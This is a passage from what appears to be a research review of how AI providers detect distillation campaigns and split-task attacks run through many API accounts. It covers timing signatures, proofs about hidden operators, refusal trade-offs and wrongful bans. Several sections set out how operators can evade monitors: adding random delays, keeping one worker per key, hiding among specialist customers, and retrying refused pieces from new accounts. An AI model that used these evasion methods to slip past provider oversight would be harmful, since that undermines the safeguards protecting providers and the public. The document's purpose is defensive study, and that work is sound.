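The variances of independent keys add up, so *R* is 1. *R* is below 1 when keys take turns and above 1 when they are busy at the same time.

Now suppose that *K* workers are each busy a share *p* of the time and send every request on one of *M* keys at random. The variance of the total is *Kp*(1 − *p*). Each key has a variance of *K*(*p*/*M*)(1 − *p*/*M*), and the variances of all *M* keys add up to *Kp*(1 − *p*/*M*). The number of workers cancels out:

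*R* = (1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/*M*)

In the example, the variance of the total is 8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 1.28, and the keys' variances add up to 8 × 0.8 × 0.98 = 6.27, so *R* is about 0.2. The total typically differs from its average by about 1.1 requests, compared with 2.5 if the keys were independent. If the workers were busy only half the time, the pattern would be weaker, with *R* at about 0.51.

Anthropic described DeepSeek's traffic as synchronised. Accounts in a synchronised campaign can still take turns, because they may all start work in the morning but alternate from second to second. To separate the two patterns, Khilar cuts the log into short blocks, for example of 20 seconds, and subtracts each block's average. Changing the length of the blocks also shows how long a worker keeps a key. If workers hold each key for a minute, the keys look independent in blocks of a few seconds, but blocks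 of several minutes show the turn-taking.

All this assumes that a worker waits for one answer before sending the next request. A relay forwards requests whenever its customers send them, so its accounts have an *R* of about 1.

### The wave left by a round-robin counter

Many programs choose keys with a round-robin counter, which goes through a list in order and then starts again. If a program sends two requests a second and each answer takes three seconds, about six neighbouring keys are busy at any time. This busy stretch moves along the list, so keys close together are busy at the same time much more often than distant ones.

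The provider can estimate the order of the keys in the operator's list by measuring how often each pair of keys is busy at the same time, then arranging the keys in the circle that best fits the measurements. In one test, Khilar recovered the exact order of a 40-key list this way. An investigator could use the order to predict which key a program will use after a ban. Relays that use a counter also produce a wave, because the wave doesn't depend on workers waiting for answers.

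If each worker has its own counter, a worker that finishes on key 7 always moves to key 8. The clue is then that requests on key 8 keep starting just after answers on key 7 end.

Timing can also be used to estimate the number of workers behind a pool, which is the group of keys that one dispatcher uses. If a pool sends two requests a second and each worker needs four seconds per request, including its pause, there must be eight workers. In Khilar's tests, the estimates were usually within half a worker of the true number, although random delays in one pool raised the estimate from eight to 9.1.

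### Tests with known dispatchers

Khilar ran a small language model on one graphics processor and wrote programs to act as its customers. Some simulated ordinary people with one key each, and others ran pools of up to 40 keys. A classifier, using thresholds Khilar had set in simulation, labelled each group by the dispatcher it seemed to use. It labelled all 12 groups correctly under light load and 11 of 12 on an overloaded server. In a later test, it also flagged all five kinds of dispatcher that were new to it.

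An overloaded server slows responses to all keys at once, which makes unrelated keys appear busy at the same time. This raises *R*, so overload can hide turn-taking but cannot create a false appearance of it.

The simulated customers also included a legitimate company that spread its work over ten keys. Under light load it had an *R* of 0.097, and a campaign with six workers and 40 keys had an *R* of 0.096. Both picked a key at random for each request, and the classifier gave them the same label.

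### Expanding from known accounts

In its main tests, Khilar's content monitor identified only a minority of a campaign's accounts but was rarely wrong about them. In the timing study, Khilar uses such accounts as a seed from which to find the rest. The program scores every other key in three ways:

- whether it tends to be busy when the seed keys are idle;
- whether requests start on it within a second of an answer ending on a seed key, or the reverse;
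- whether it is busy at the same moments as the seed keys.

The provider doesn't know which dispatcher the operator uses, so the program has to choose a score. It leaves out each seed key in turn, checks which score ranks the omitted key highest, and uses that score for the whole search.

The table gives the AUC after 20 minutes, starting from 20% of each pool. Khilar designed the first analysis after collecting the data, but settled the method before the second analysis.

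| How the dispatcher chooses a key | First analysis, 703 keys | Fixed method, 742 keys |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.94 | 0.92–0.95 |
| At random (the legitimate company) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| By a fixed calculation from the task's ID | Not tested | 0.94 |
| Two keys per request, keeping the first answer | Not tested | 0.98 |
| A separate counter for each worker | 0.85 | Not tested |
| The next key after the provider refuses a request | Not tested | 0.79–0.81 |
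| The same key for up to 60 seconds | Not tested | 0.64–0.74 |
| One counter shared by all workers | Not tested | 0.72 |
| The key with the fewest requests in progress | 0.62 | Not tested |

The program did poorly with a shared counter because each key's activity is related mainly to that of its neighbours on the list, so a few seed keys reveal little about the rest. It did no better than guessing for agents that kept one key for a whole task.

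Even with an AUC of 0.95, a provider with many customers would find many unrelated keys ranked above a campaign's key. On average, 5% of unrelated keys would rank higher, or 150 out of 3,000 and 5,000 out of 100,000. A few badly ranked campaign keys can account for much of that average, so the top of the list may be more accurate. In the first analysis, Khilar took as many top-ranked keys as the pool contained. Of these, 72% belonged to the pool with random choice, 59% with separate counters and 29% with choosing the key that had the fewest requests. A provider wouldn't know the size of the pool, and precision would probably be lower among more keys.

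The AUC fell by 0.05 to 0.15 when half of the seed keys did not belong to the pool.

Khilar argues that 20 minutes is fast enough to find more accounts before a provider bans the first ones. 许 reports that Anthropic's fastest bans came less than two hours after an attack began. But Khilar's content monitor examines a week of traffic at a time, so it could not supply the seed that quickly. A provider would need a faster initial detector, such as a classifier that checks individual requests.

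### Searching without known accounts

Khilar also developed a blind search for cases where the provider has no seed because no content alarm has identified any of the campaign's accounts. The search compares every pair of keys on the service and looks for the wave that a round-robin counter leaves.

Unrelated keys sometimes appear connected by chance, and a larger service has more of these matches. According to Khilar's formula, doubling the number of keys doubles the time needed to find a wave, and doubling the wave's strength cuts that time to a quarter.

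On the small test service, the search found all 40 keys of a pool with a shared counter and selected none of the simulated people. It could also find campaigns that content monitoring misses, because what a request says doesn't affect the wave. The content monitor caught campaigns of carefully selected real prompts only 4% of the time.

### Real relays in a production trace

For a more realistic test, Khilar used records from Chutes, a platform that runs AI models for its customers. Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) published a year of the platform's logs in *A Year in LLM Serving*, covering 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users. The logs include an anonymous user ID, the model, and the start and finish times for each request, but no prompts. Nixon and colleagues noticed that many users of one popular model became active at about the same time. They suggest that some of these users may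 have been related accounts that spread traffic to stay under the platform's limits, but they didn't test this.

Khilar took three one-hour windows from the logs, with 3,014, 1,611 and 3,069 active accounts. Khilar used the first for development, then froze the code and ran it once on each of the other two. The logs contain no known campaigns, so Khilar added 11 simulated pools to each window and gave their answers realistic durations.

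Expansion from a seed still worked. For the four dispatchers at the top of the table, the AUC was between 0.94 and 1.00 in every window. The classifier gave 10 of the 11 pools the same label as on the test service, and it left at least 96% of randomly chosen groups of real accounts unflagged.

The blind search failed to find the planted ring among all the accounts in any window. Real traffic was noisier than the simulated customers' traffic, and Khilar estimates that the search needs about 2.8 times as long as predicted from the simulations.

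The search did find a group that Khilar had not planted. In the first window, 46 accounts each completed between 183 and 191 requests, almost all to one model. If a dispatcher had assigned the requests at random, a typical account would have been about 14 requests above or below the average, and the probability of counts this even would be around 10⁻³⁰. The classifier labelled the group a relay with a round-robin counter. The search used timing, not the number of requests, so the nearly equal counts are separate evidence that the accounts shared a dispatcher.

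A second group, in the third window, had 56 accounts with 167 to 175 completed requests each. The planned search missed it, and Khilar found it by searching again among the 867 heavier users. Results from unplanned searches usually deserve less trust, since an analyst can keep searching until something turns up, but these counts were again far too similar for chance to be a plausible explanation.

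Outsiders do not know what the groups were for. The pattern matches a setting in open-source software that spreads requests over several keys. The accounts could belong to a distiller, a reseller or a customer with an ordinary reason to split work among several accounts. Khilar did not try to identify the owners.

Equal request counts alone would be a poor test for relays. In another group in the third window, sixteen accounts sent exactly 273 requests each, but each account used a different model and they were all busy at the same moments. Khilar thinks this was a benchmark that sent each prompt to many models for comparison.

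The search would take much longer on larger services. According to Khilar's formula, it needed 59 minutes to find the 46-account relay among 3,014 accounts. If the traffic were equally noisy, finding the same relay among 100,000 accounts would take about 33 hours. Searching only the more heavily used accounts would be faster, but it would miss an operator who kept each account's use low.

Khilar recorded 68 predictions before the experiments, and 52 held. On the test service and in an earlier study of public chat logs, 42 of 52 predictions held, compared with 10 of 16 in the two later Chutes windows. Two of those 10 are weak evidence because they concerned the revised formula for search times, which in nearly every case predicted only that the search would find nothing within the hour.

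### Testing a link by delaying answers

A provider that already suspects a link can test it with an experiment. In Khilar's version, the provider secretly decides at random, for each request, whether to delay the end of the answer by 150 milliseconds, and does so for about half of them. If the same worker sends its next request on another key, a delayed answer makes that request late too. The provider can then reassign the random choices in simulation, thousands of times if necessary, and count how often chance produces an equally large effect.

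For several pools, the test linked two separate halves with a p-value of 0.0005, the lowest possible with the number of reassignments used. In two runs, none of 50 groups of simulated people had a p-value below 0.01. The runs lasted about an hour or less, whereas the slowdown test in Khilar's content study took 12 weeks.

Like the slowdown test, this one doesn't separate campaigns from innocent customers who share a dispatcher, because the innocent company's keys reacted much as the campaigns' keys did. Small random delays in an operator's software also made the effect undetectable within the test period.

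### The throughput cost of hiding

Khilar also simulated an operator who knew about all the detectors and controlled 40 keys. The simulated traffic ran alongside the real traffic from the two later Chutes windows. The table compares the fastest strategy that evaded every detector with a round-robin counter under the same limits.

| Limit on each key | Workers | Throughput kept by the best evader |
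|---|---|---|
| 15 requests a minute | 8 | 98–106% |
| 3 requests a minute | 8 | 55–61% |
| 3 requests a minute | 40 | 83–87% |

When quotas were generous, hiding caused essentially no delay. It caused a large delay only when quotas were tight and the operator could run few requests at once, in which case collecting a set of answers would take 16 to 18 days instead of ten. An operator could recover the lost speed by adding accounts and workers. Khilar doesn't estimate the price of these, which might matter more to a large laboratory than the delay.

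A limit of three requests a minute would also interrupt legitimate work. Nixon and colleagues found that about 80% of repeat requests on Chutes came within ten seconds of the same user's previous request to the same model. That figure doesn't describe a typical customer, because a few very heavy users produce most of the platform's traffic. But coding agents often send requests in quick succession, so a provider might apply such a strict limit only to new or unverified accounts.

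In Khilar's simulations, the classifier still detected a shared counter despite random delays, and the longest delays roughly halved the throughput of an operator with eight workers. Expansion from a seed was much less robust to delays. Small random delays cut its AUC for a shared counter from 0.91–0.97 to 0.69.

Expansion is therefore most useful against operators who use ordinary software and haven't tried to disguise their timing. Khilar argues that the campaigns disclosed so far fit this description, but that is an inference, because Anthropic's February post describes load balancing without identifying the software. Some timing patterns are also provably impossible to distinguish from honest use, however much data the provider collects.

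### How innocent shared setups affect precision

Independent customers were not the main source of false alarms on the test service. The blind search for waves selected no simulated person's key in 2,000 opportunities, so its true error rate is probably below 0.15%. At that rate, it could still wrongly select up to 150 of 100,000 keys, and real traffic is noisier.

A harder problem is that some innocent customers really do share a dispatcher. If *c* campaigns and *b* innocent shared setups are active, and the search finds all of them and nothing else, then

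precision = *c* / (*c* + *b*)

If campaigns and innocent setups are equally common, half of the alarms are correct. With ten innocent setups for every campaign, precision is 1/11, or about 9%, and an analyst must investigate 11 groups to find one campaign. With a hundred, precision is about 1%. The formula overstates precision if campaigns are harder to find than innocent setups. If the search found every innocent setup but only half of the campaigns, the 9% would fall to about 5%.

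A setup counts towards *b* only if it uses accounts the provider has not already linked. A company that rotates ten keys within one organisation causes no confusion, because the provider can see from its own records that the keys belong together. Resellers and teams that share separately registered accounts count.

The Chutes data give a rough estimate of how common such setups are. Each window had between 1,611 and 3,069 active accounts, including one group of real accounts that appeared to rotate requests. At the same rate, a service with 100,000 active accounts would have about 33 to 62 such groups. If all of them were innocent and one campaign was also active, about 2 or 3% of alarms would be correct. The estimate comes from three hours of data from one open platform, and Khilar expects fewer such groups at a provider that ties accounts to verified identities.

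Software that shares credentials among customers is common. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) examined five open-source gateways, which are programs that forward customers' requests to AI providers, and found that none gave each customer a separate provider credential by default. It studied a privacy problem, in which one customer can learn whether another has sent a particular prompt, and did not measure timing. A gateway could trigger an alarm about linked accounts if it rotates requests over several separately registered accounts, but not if it sends everything through one account.

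Khilar recommends using timing only to find more accounts linked to one already flagged for distillation, not as grounds for an accusation by itself. This avoids most of the problem with innocent setups if the first flag is correct. If a content monitor wrongly flagged a company's benchmark as distillation, the timing search would probably find the company's remaining accounts, since it ranked the innocent company's keys with an AUC of 1.00, higher than for any campaign.

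## Proofs about operators who hide the links

An experiment can show that one monitor missed a campaign, but a better monitor might have caught it. A proof can cover every monitor that uses the same records, including those nobody has built yet. Each proof depends on assumptions, and a provider that can make one of them false may be able to do better than the proof's limit.

### Campaigns that look like honest groups

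Suppose that in one week out of five, an honest group of accounts sends requests with the same statistical pattern as a distillation campaign's. If the provider allows false alarms in at most 1% of weeks without a campaign, its monitor can flag at most 5% of the weeks that contain the honest group, because flagging more would exceed that limit. The monitor can't distinguish those weeks from weeks with the campaign, so it catches the campaign at most 5% of the time.

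Khilar proves the general version in the content study. If the honest group appears in a share π of weeks and the false-alarm limit is α, then

chance of catching the campaign ≤ α / π

The argument comes from research on hiding messages in ordinary-looking data, and it applies however the monitor works. Its strength depends on how common the honest group is. If the group appears in only one week in 200, the limit is above 100%, so it rules nothing out. The monitor could then flag the group every time and still have few false alarms overall.

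The proof also assumes that whether the group appears in a given week is unrelated to the rest of that week's traffic. If the honest group were students who appear only in term time, a provider could treat the same pattern in August as suspicious. A relay's customers write real requests, but its traffic may still not match ordinary traffic exactly, because, as Khilar notes, an account carrying many people's conversations may be less coherent than one person's.

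The timing study applies the same argument to request times. If each worker in a campaign stays on its own key, each key in the log has one steady user. Unrelated customers running batch jobs produce the same log. Khilar proves that a timing test that flags such customers at most 1% of the time also flags the campaign at most 1% of the time. Delaying answers to see whether other accounts react doesn't help, because no worker moves between accounts. The assumption that accounts with one operator share workers is false here.

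Hiding from content and timing monitors at once takes more resources. Suppose that a content monitor's evidence against an account, *z*, grows with the square root of the number of requests the account has carried, *v*:

*z* = ε√*v*

Here ε measures how unusual each request is. If ε is 0.1 and the monitor raises an alarm at *z* = 3, an account can make 900 requests before the alarm. A campaign of 90,000 requests then needs at least 100 accounts. An operator's eight workers would have to move to a new account at least 92 times in total, and after each move a request starts on one account soon after an answer ends on another. The proof guarantees that this trace exists, but not that it will be detected, because one such coincidence is weak evidence. An operator with 100 workers leaves no such trace, and Anthropic has described a relay that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

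### How a small difference delays detection

Few campaigns will match honest traffic exactly. If some difference persists, a provider can add up weak evidence from week to week until it is strong enough for an alarm. For the best possible test of this kind, Khilar gives the approximate average wait:

weeks until detection ≈ ln(1/α) / *D*

In this formula, α is the chance of any false alarm over the whole period, not per week. *D* is the relative entropy between weeks with and without the campaign, which measures how much evidence an average campaign week provides.

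Suppose a monitor raises an alarm in 50% of weeks with a campaign and 1% of weeks without one. *D* is then about 1.6, and with α at 1% the average wait is about three weeks. If the operator's disguise cuts the weekly detection rate from 50% to 10%, *D* falls to about 0.14 and the wait rises to about 32 weeks. The monitor would still detect a campaign that ran long enough, but the operator may finish before then.

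The best possible test requires exact knowledge of how weeks with and without a campaign behave, which no provider has. Khilar's practical version compares each week with past weeks and limits how much evidence one week can add. With 320 past samples, a week adds at most 2.24 units of evidence, and an alarm at α = 1% needs 4.6, so even an obvious campaign runs into a third week before it triggers the alarm. By then, the maths campaign in Khilar's experiments would have raised the small model's score by 12.7 percentage points, compared with 8.8 after one week.

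In the development weeks, one version of the monitor typically took until week 15 under this rule to catch a campaign that was half ordinary prompts. In the later weeks, it usually raised no alarm within the 16 weeks that Khilar simulated, and the version that scores up to 20 groups raised an alarm in only 25% of runs. The formula also assumes that the evidence from different weeks is independent and that the campaign continues, so it does not cover an operator who collects enough answers in a month and stops.

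### The square-root limit on hidden requests

An operator could stay close to ordinary traffic by sending only slightly more of the requests it needs than other customers do. Khilar calculates how many extra requests could escape even an ideal monitor. If a share *p* of ordinary requests would be useful to the operator, and the campaign sends *n* requests in total, then

extra useful requests ≈ √(2*p*(1 − *p*) *n* ln(1/α))

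In WildChat, the chat logs that Khilar used, *p* was 1.48% for maths. Over 12 weeks at 1,640 requests a week, a campaign would contain about 291 useful requests if it copied ordinary traffic exactly. The formula allows about 51 more. Running the campaign for four times as long only doubles that extra, to about 103, so the operator gains fewer extra requests per week the longer it hides. For comparison, Khilar's main training experiments used 3,000 requests.

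This limit applies to a monitor that already has a list of the accounts to watch and an exact description of ordinary traffic. Such a monitor would need three or four requests, on average, to detect a campaign in which half of the requests were useful. Khilar's three main monitors had no list, and they caught such a campaign at most 4% of the time.

Without a list, an operator can hide among real customers who specialise in the subject, and the limit then applies to the number of accounts. If 250 of 100,000 customers (0.25%) focus on maths, the operator can add about 14 similar accounts for 12 weeks before an ideal monitor would notice the increase. For a subject that 10% of customers work on, the same formula gives about 92 accounts. Programming may be that common on many API services, so an operator collecting programming answers might be able to hide many more accounts than one collecting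 maths answers.

### Two worlds with identical logs

Khilar's proofs concern campaigns that send many requests, but a harmful project may need only a few, each of which looks harmless. Brown and colleagues showed that a weaker model that could solve none of a set of hard security exercises alone solved 37 to 40% of them when it could send separate pieces to a stronger model.

Sun and colleagues examine what a provider can do if the pieces come from accounts it cannot connect. The provider knows which requests it can link (the linkable groups), but the harm depends on which answers one party can combine.

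The central argument compares two worlds. In both, three accounts with no visible link ask for pieces A, B and C, which together complete a harmful task. In one world, a single operator holds all three accounts and combines the answers, while in the other the accounts belong to three strangers who share nothing. The text, order and timing of the requests are the same in both worlds, as are the account details.

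Any monitor must behave identically in the two worlds. It receives the same first request in both, so it makes the same decision. The history is then the same when the second request arrives, and so on. (If the monitor makes random choices, we compare the two worlds using the same random choices.) If it allows all three requests, it lets an attack succeed in one world and serves three honest customers in the other.

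A more capable language model would not change this. It could summarise the requests, draft the answers, score them or learn from past traffic, but its conclusions would all come from the same log, so they would be the same in both worlds. To tell the worlds apart, the provider needs evidence from outside the log, such as proof of identity or a record of where someone used the answers.

### The cost of blocking a piece

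The provider can still stop attacks by refusing requests that might be part of one, but it will also refuse some innocent customers. Sun and colleagues calculate the minimum harm to those customers. They assume that the provider knows exactly what each request supplies but cannot tell which of several requests for the same piece comes from the attacker.

Suppose that a task needs three pieces, which 10, 25 and 40 innocent customers also request. Without any one piece the attack fails, so the cheapest defence is to refuse everyone who asks for the rarest. Full protection then costs 10 innocent requests. If the provider does this in only one campaign out of ten, chosen at random, it blocks one innocent request per campaign on average, and 90% of attacks succeed. In general, if each attacker gets one attempt per piece,

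attack success ≥ 1 − *B* / *D*

*B* is the expected number of innocent requests that the provider blocks, and *D* is the number it must block for full protection. (This *D* is unrelated to the one in Khilar's formula.) With several tasks, *D* is the number of innocent requests the provider blocks when it blocks a task's rarest piece, summed over the tasks.

Sun and colleagues applied this to their 91 programming tasks, for which they had 11,393 matched innocent requests. Each matched request asks for the same piece as an attacker's request but comes from someone who doesn't combine it with the other pieces. Full protection would block 1,998 of the innocent requests, or 17.54%. If the provider blocked no more than 1% of the innocent requests, at least 94% of attacks would succeed.

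Protection sacrifices less legitimate use when several harmful tasks need the same piece, because refusing that piece disrupts all of them. In one calculation, the loss under full protection was 13.41% when tasks shared 80% of their pieces. If no innocent customer asks for one of the necessary pieces, the provider can refuse it without losing any legitimate use. The trade-off in the proof therefore applies only to tasks whose every piece is also requested by innocent customers. How many real harmful projects fit that description is an open question.

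### Recurring customers and repeated attempts

The figure of 17.54% assumes that every innocent project comes from an account the provider has never seen. Providers often know more than that. If an established customer asks for a piece month after month, and an attacker asks for it from a new account, the provider can refuse it to new accounts and still serve the customer.

The most favourable arrangement keeps the same requests and changes only which accounts send them, so that all the innocent requests for each piece come from one stable, recognisable group. The provider refuses the group's first request for the rarest piece of each task and allows the rest. This stops every attack while refusing 91 innocent requests, one per task, or 0.80% of the total.

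Real customers probably fall between the two extremes. Sun and colleagues also assigned innocent projects to groups at random. When at most 1% of innocent requests could be blocked, a rule that refused new groups let a median of 80% of attacks succeed. Fewer than 36% succeeded in the 5% of arrangements where the rule worked best. They don't claim that any of these arrangements resembles a real provider's customers.

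Repeated attempts remove most of the benefit. If an attacker can try again after a refusal, the provider has to refuse every attempt. Innocent customers try again too, and the provider refuses them each time as well. If β is the share of innocent requests that the provider may refuse, *d* is the share it must refuse for full protection against a single attempt, and *R* is the number of attempts, then

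attack success ≥ 1 − β / (*d* × (*R* − (*R* − 1)β))

In the favourable arrangement, *d* is 0.80%, so a 1% limit stops every attack that gets one attempt. With the same limit, 37% of attacks succeed when attackers get two attempts and 92% when they get sixteen.

Much of this increase comes from counting every refusal. A customer refused sixteen times uses sixteen times as much of the allowance as one refused once. If the limit instead applied to the share of innocent projects that never get through, the formula would no longer depend on the number of attempts. Which count is fairer depends on whether an innocent customer minds the repeated refusals or only the final result.

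Repeated attempts cause a second problem that doesn't depend on the count. Suppose an attacker needs four pieces and each request has an independent 30% chance of getting through. The attack succeeds less than 1% of the time with one attempt per piece, 48% with five, and 99% with sixteen. The attacker can also learn which kinds of request pass. In a simulation, an attacker that learned only from whether requests passed reached a success rate of 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for one that never changed its approach. The provider gets no comparable feedback, because a refusal doesn't reveal whether the customer was innocent.

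### A test on 91 tasks

Sun and colleagues also tested ten policies, one of which blocked nothing. A policy could refuse at most 1% of matched innocent requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. They used most of the 91 tasks to train the defences, set their thresholds or train the simulated attacker, which left 21 for the main test. The table shows some results for attackers who had one attempt per piece, along with an ideal reference that has information no provider holds.

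| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | Matched innocent requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| A language model reads a running summary of related requests | 97.6% | 0.64% |
| An adaptation of the clustering monitor by Brown and colleagues | 100% | 0% |
| Exact knowledge of what each request supplies, with one record for the whole service | 0% | 22.3% |
| Ideal reference: knowledge of who combines the answers | 0% | 0% |

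The running summary was the best of the policies that stayed within both limits. Knowing exactly what each request supplied was not enough, because the policy still had to choose whose requests to add together. With one record for the whole service, it treated strangers as if they were working together and refused more than a fifth of the matched requests. With a separate record for each linkable group, it refused none of the matched requests but missed every attack that used new accounts.

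On tasks from 11 further families that the defences had never seen, every policy within the limits let at least 99% of attacks succeed on the first attempt. When innocent demand for the same pieces was high, all attacks succeeded within two attempts. With only one matched innocent request per attack request, the running summary limited the success rate to 40% on the first attempt, but 84% of attacks had succeeded by the fifth.

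Sun and colleagues also checked that their test could register a successful defence. In a version where attack requests were easier to recognise, one simple method stopped all single-attempt attacks within the limits. After one retry, about 99% of attacks succeeded.

These experiments are weaker evidence than the proofs. Every matched request opened with the same passage, which the original attack requests lacked. Four methods read only the first 400 characters of each request, so they almost never reached the part of a matched request that described what the customer wanted. When Sun and colleagues removed the passage, the methods' scores no longer separated the original attack requests from the matched ones, as the two-worlds argument predicts. But the results in the table come from the version with the passage, and monitors that read whole requests might have performed differently.

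The choice of a 1% limit on matched requests also matters. In one simulated stream, matched requests were only 0.061% of innocent traffic. The policy that kept one record for the whole service refused about a quarter of them, or about 16 per 100,000 innocent requests. Sun and colleagues argue that adding unrelated traffic makes refusals look rarer without helping the customers who are refused. Their objection is fair if those customers are, for example, security researchers whose work depends on the refused requests. A provider might still accept those refusals to prevent a sufficiently serious harm, although no provider has the exact knowledge this policy used.

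### Why clustering monitors did better elsewhere

Two earlier results look much more favourable. Brown and colleagues caught 65.8% of distributed attacks by clustering transcripts from different accounts. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that uses no account information. It compares each request with earlier ones and is trained to place pieces of the same harmful goal close together. It recognised more than 76% of harmful goals, with a false-alarm rate below 0.2%. Bowen Sun is the lead author of both *TwinGate* and the paper on unlinkable accounts.

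The innocent traffic explains much of the difference. Brown and colleagues hid attacks among ordinary coding and web-browsing conversations. The *TwinGate* data included harmless projects with several parts, but the researchers did not deliberately include innocent customers who needed the same pieces as the attackers. In both tests, a monitor could therefore do well by recognising an unusual subject. In the later study, five of eight scoring methods also separated requests for the relevant pieces from unrelated traffic very well, with AUCs of about 0.97 to 0.99, but they failed to identify which of those requests would contribute to an attack.

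The studies also use different measures of success. Brown and colleagues counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests, whereas Sun and colleagues counted an attack as stopped only if the attacker never obtained a necessary piece. An attacker who is refused once and gets the piece on the next attempt would count as caught in the first study and successful in the second. The clustering monitor refused something in 1.47% of harmless conversations, while the later study allowed refusals of only 0.5% of unrelated requests. These rates are not directly comparable because a conversation can contain several requests, but the later limit was probably stricter.

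The later study's versions of these monitors were also weaker than the originals. Its clustering monitor used a small language model that gave nearly every request the same score once the shared passage was gone. Its version of TwinGate initially read less than 5% of each request, and it still blocked nothing within the limits after the researchers fixed this. The 100% success rate against the adapted clustering monitor therefore doesn't show that the original would fail completely.

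The favourable results and the proofs are compatible. Clustering can help if a project's pieces are unusual and the attacker doesn't persist after a refusal. If honest customers often ask for the same pieces from new accounts, no monitor that relies on the log can avoid the trade-off. Public data don't show who combines the answers, so it is unknown which case is more common at a real provider. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker could still hide evidence from their monitor and complete part of a task.

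### Conditions that weaken the proofs

The proofs are much weaker if the provider can reliably link accounts using evidence outside the requests. If three accounts shared a verified document, the provider could link them and keep a single record of the pieces they had received. Information from another company about who used the answers would also help the provider tell the two worlds apart. The ideal reference in the table shows how much such evidence could help, although real links would be less complete and sometimes wrong.

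Making identities costly helps in a different way. Douceur had already shown that one party can present many identities if nobody checks them, and refusing new accounts and limiting retries both depend on new accounts being hard to get. The cost would have to be high to deter a small project. In the tests on 11 further families, an average attack used 3.45 accounts when the provider blocked nothing, and 5.42 against the policy that refused the most, with up to five attempts per piece. At $100 per account, those accounts would cost about $345 to $542. A pool the size of Alibaba's first, with nearly 5,000 accounts, would cost almost $500,000 more at that price, though a large laboratory might pay it.

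Limits on retries keep the attacker closer to the single-attempt case, but a provider can enforce them only if it recognises that a new request is a retry. An operator can get around a per-account limit by using a new account for each attempt. A waiting period for every new account would slow such an operator, but it would also slow honest new users.

The provider can also restrict what customers do with the answers. If an agent works only inside the provider's systems and can use only a few specific tools, the provider can observe where its results go and stop it from combining them. This doesn't work for ordinary text or code, which a customer can copy into a shared file.

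## Wrong bans, privacy and identity checks

A provider that suspects two accounts have the same operator can ignore them, delay an answer by a few seconds, make the accounts share a usage limit, ask for a passport, or ban both. If the suspicion is wrong, some of these responses harm an innocent customer far more than others, so the provider needs to be more certain before using them.

### Matching the response to the certainty

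Suppose that *p* is the probability that a suspicion is correct, *H* is the harm a response prevents if it is correct, and *C* is the harm to customers if it is wrong. On average, the response does more good than harm when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

Suppose delaying an answer does 1 unit of harm to an innocent customer and prevents 5 units of harm if the customer is guilty. A provider can then justify the delay once *p*, the probability that the customer is guilty, exceeds about 17%. If a ban does 50 units of harm to an innocent customer and prevents 10 if the customer is guilty, *p* must exceed about 83%. These values are invented, and real ones would be hard to estimate.

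For a ban, *p* is the probability that two accounts share an operator and that this operator is breaking a rule. If a provider is 90% sure of the link, and 80% sure that an operator running both accounts is breaking a rule, *p* is 72%.

| Response | What the provider needs to believe | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Have staff review the accounts | The accounts may be linked | Some loss of privacy |
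| Delay or refuse one request | The request is dangerous, whoever sent it | A wait or a lost answer |
| Apply one usage limit to all the accounts | The accounts share an operator | Strangers compete for one allowance |
| Ask for identity documents | The accounts may share an operator who is breaking a rule | Honest customers hand over documents or leave |
| Ban all the accounts | They share an operator, and that operator broke a rule | Customers lose their access and perhaps their work |

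A timing alarm with no known account behind it might be correct only 2 or 3% of the time, so it could justify a review but little else.

OpenAI already uses graduated responses. It may delay an answer while it runs more checks. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests to GPT-5 or a later model, it receives errors and a warning email, and loses access if the requests continue, usually after seven days. When one end user clearly breaks the rules, OpenAI can block only that user's identifier. OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock an identifier, so a user blocked by mistake may stay blocked permanently.

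According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, one user's suspicious activity can get a developer's whole organisation suspended if the developer doesn't send user identifiers. If the developer does send them, the suspension can be limited to that user. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* (2026) describes how a legitimate gateway passes the identifiers on to providers for this reason.

### How one mistake spreads

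In April 2026 Anthropic cut off more than 60 accounts at a company called Belo. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reports that access returned after 15 hours and that the ban was apparently a false positive. According to the letter quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude shut down firm without explanation*, Anthropic's staff had checked the automated signals before the ban, so human review did not prevent it.

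The accounts did belong to one company, so a better method of linking accounts would not have helped. The error was in the accusation, or in applying it to everyone. A Hacker News user, alpinisme, makes a similar but unconfirmed complaint in *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*. About 70 people at an agricultural technology company each received an email about their own account, with a form for a personal appeal. The user searched for a personal mistake before learning on the company's chat that everyone had received the same email.

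A wrong link can extend a ban to many other people's accounts. For example, 30 students might do a security exercise over a university network. One of them has returned after a ban, and the provider correctly links the new account to the old one. It then links the accounts of the 29 classmates, who share an address and send nearly identical prompts. One classmate pays with a card from a part-time employer that has 40 other accounts. A program that joins every linked pair into one group would connect 70 active accounts to the ban, although only one belongs to the banned student.

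Certainty falls with each step away from the banned account. If every link is 95% reliable and errors are independent, a chain of three links is correct about 86% of the time and a chain of ten about 60%. The links between the classmates are much less reliable than 95%. A provider can limit wrong bans by requiring separate evidence of abuse from each account before banning it.

Relays put a different group at risk, namely their customers. The relay that Okta described had 872 active customers, who would all have their service interrupted if its pool were banned. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, notes that some buyers may not realise that discounted access violates the provider's terms. The provider still has good reason to close the pool, because the relay broke the rules, but it would have much less reason to ban customers' private accounts for resembling the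 pool.

When a pool of accounts runs on stolen keys, banning those accounts also locks out the people whose keys were stolen. Kirk describes a software architect who was billed $25,000 for usage he had not authorised. Replacing the stolen key would stop the thief without closing the owner's account.

### What appeals reveal about errors

Anthropic publishes figures on bans and appeals every six months. The table combines data from its *Platform Security* (2025) and *System Trust and Reporting* (2025 and 2026) with its figures for late 2025.

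| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned bans as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

These figures cover bans for every kind of violation, so they give no error rate for linked accounts. Between the last two periods, bans rose about eightfold and overturned bans about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes or become better at correcting them.

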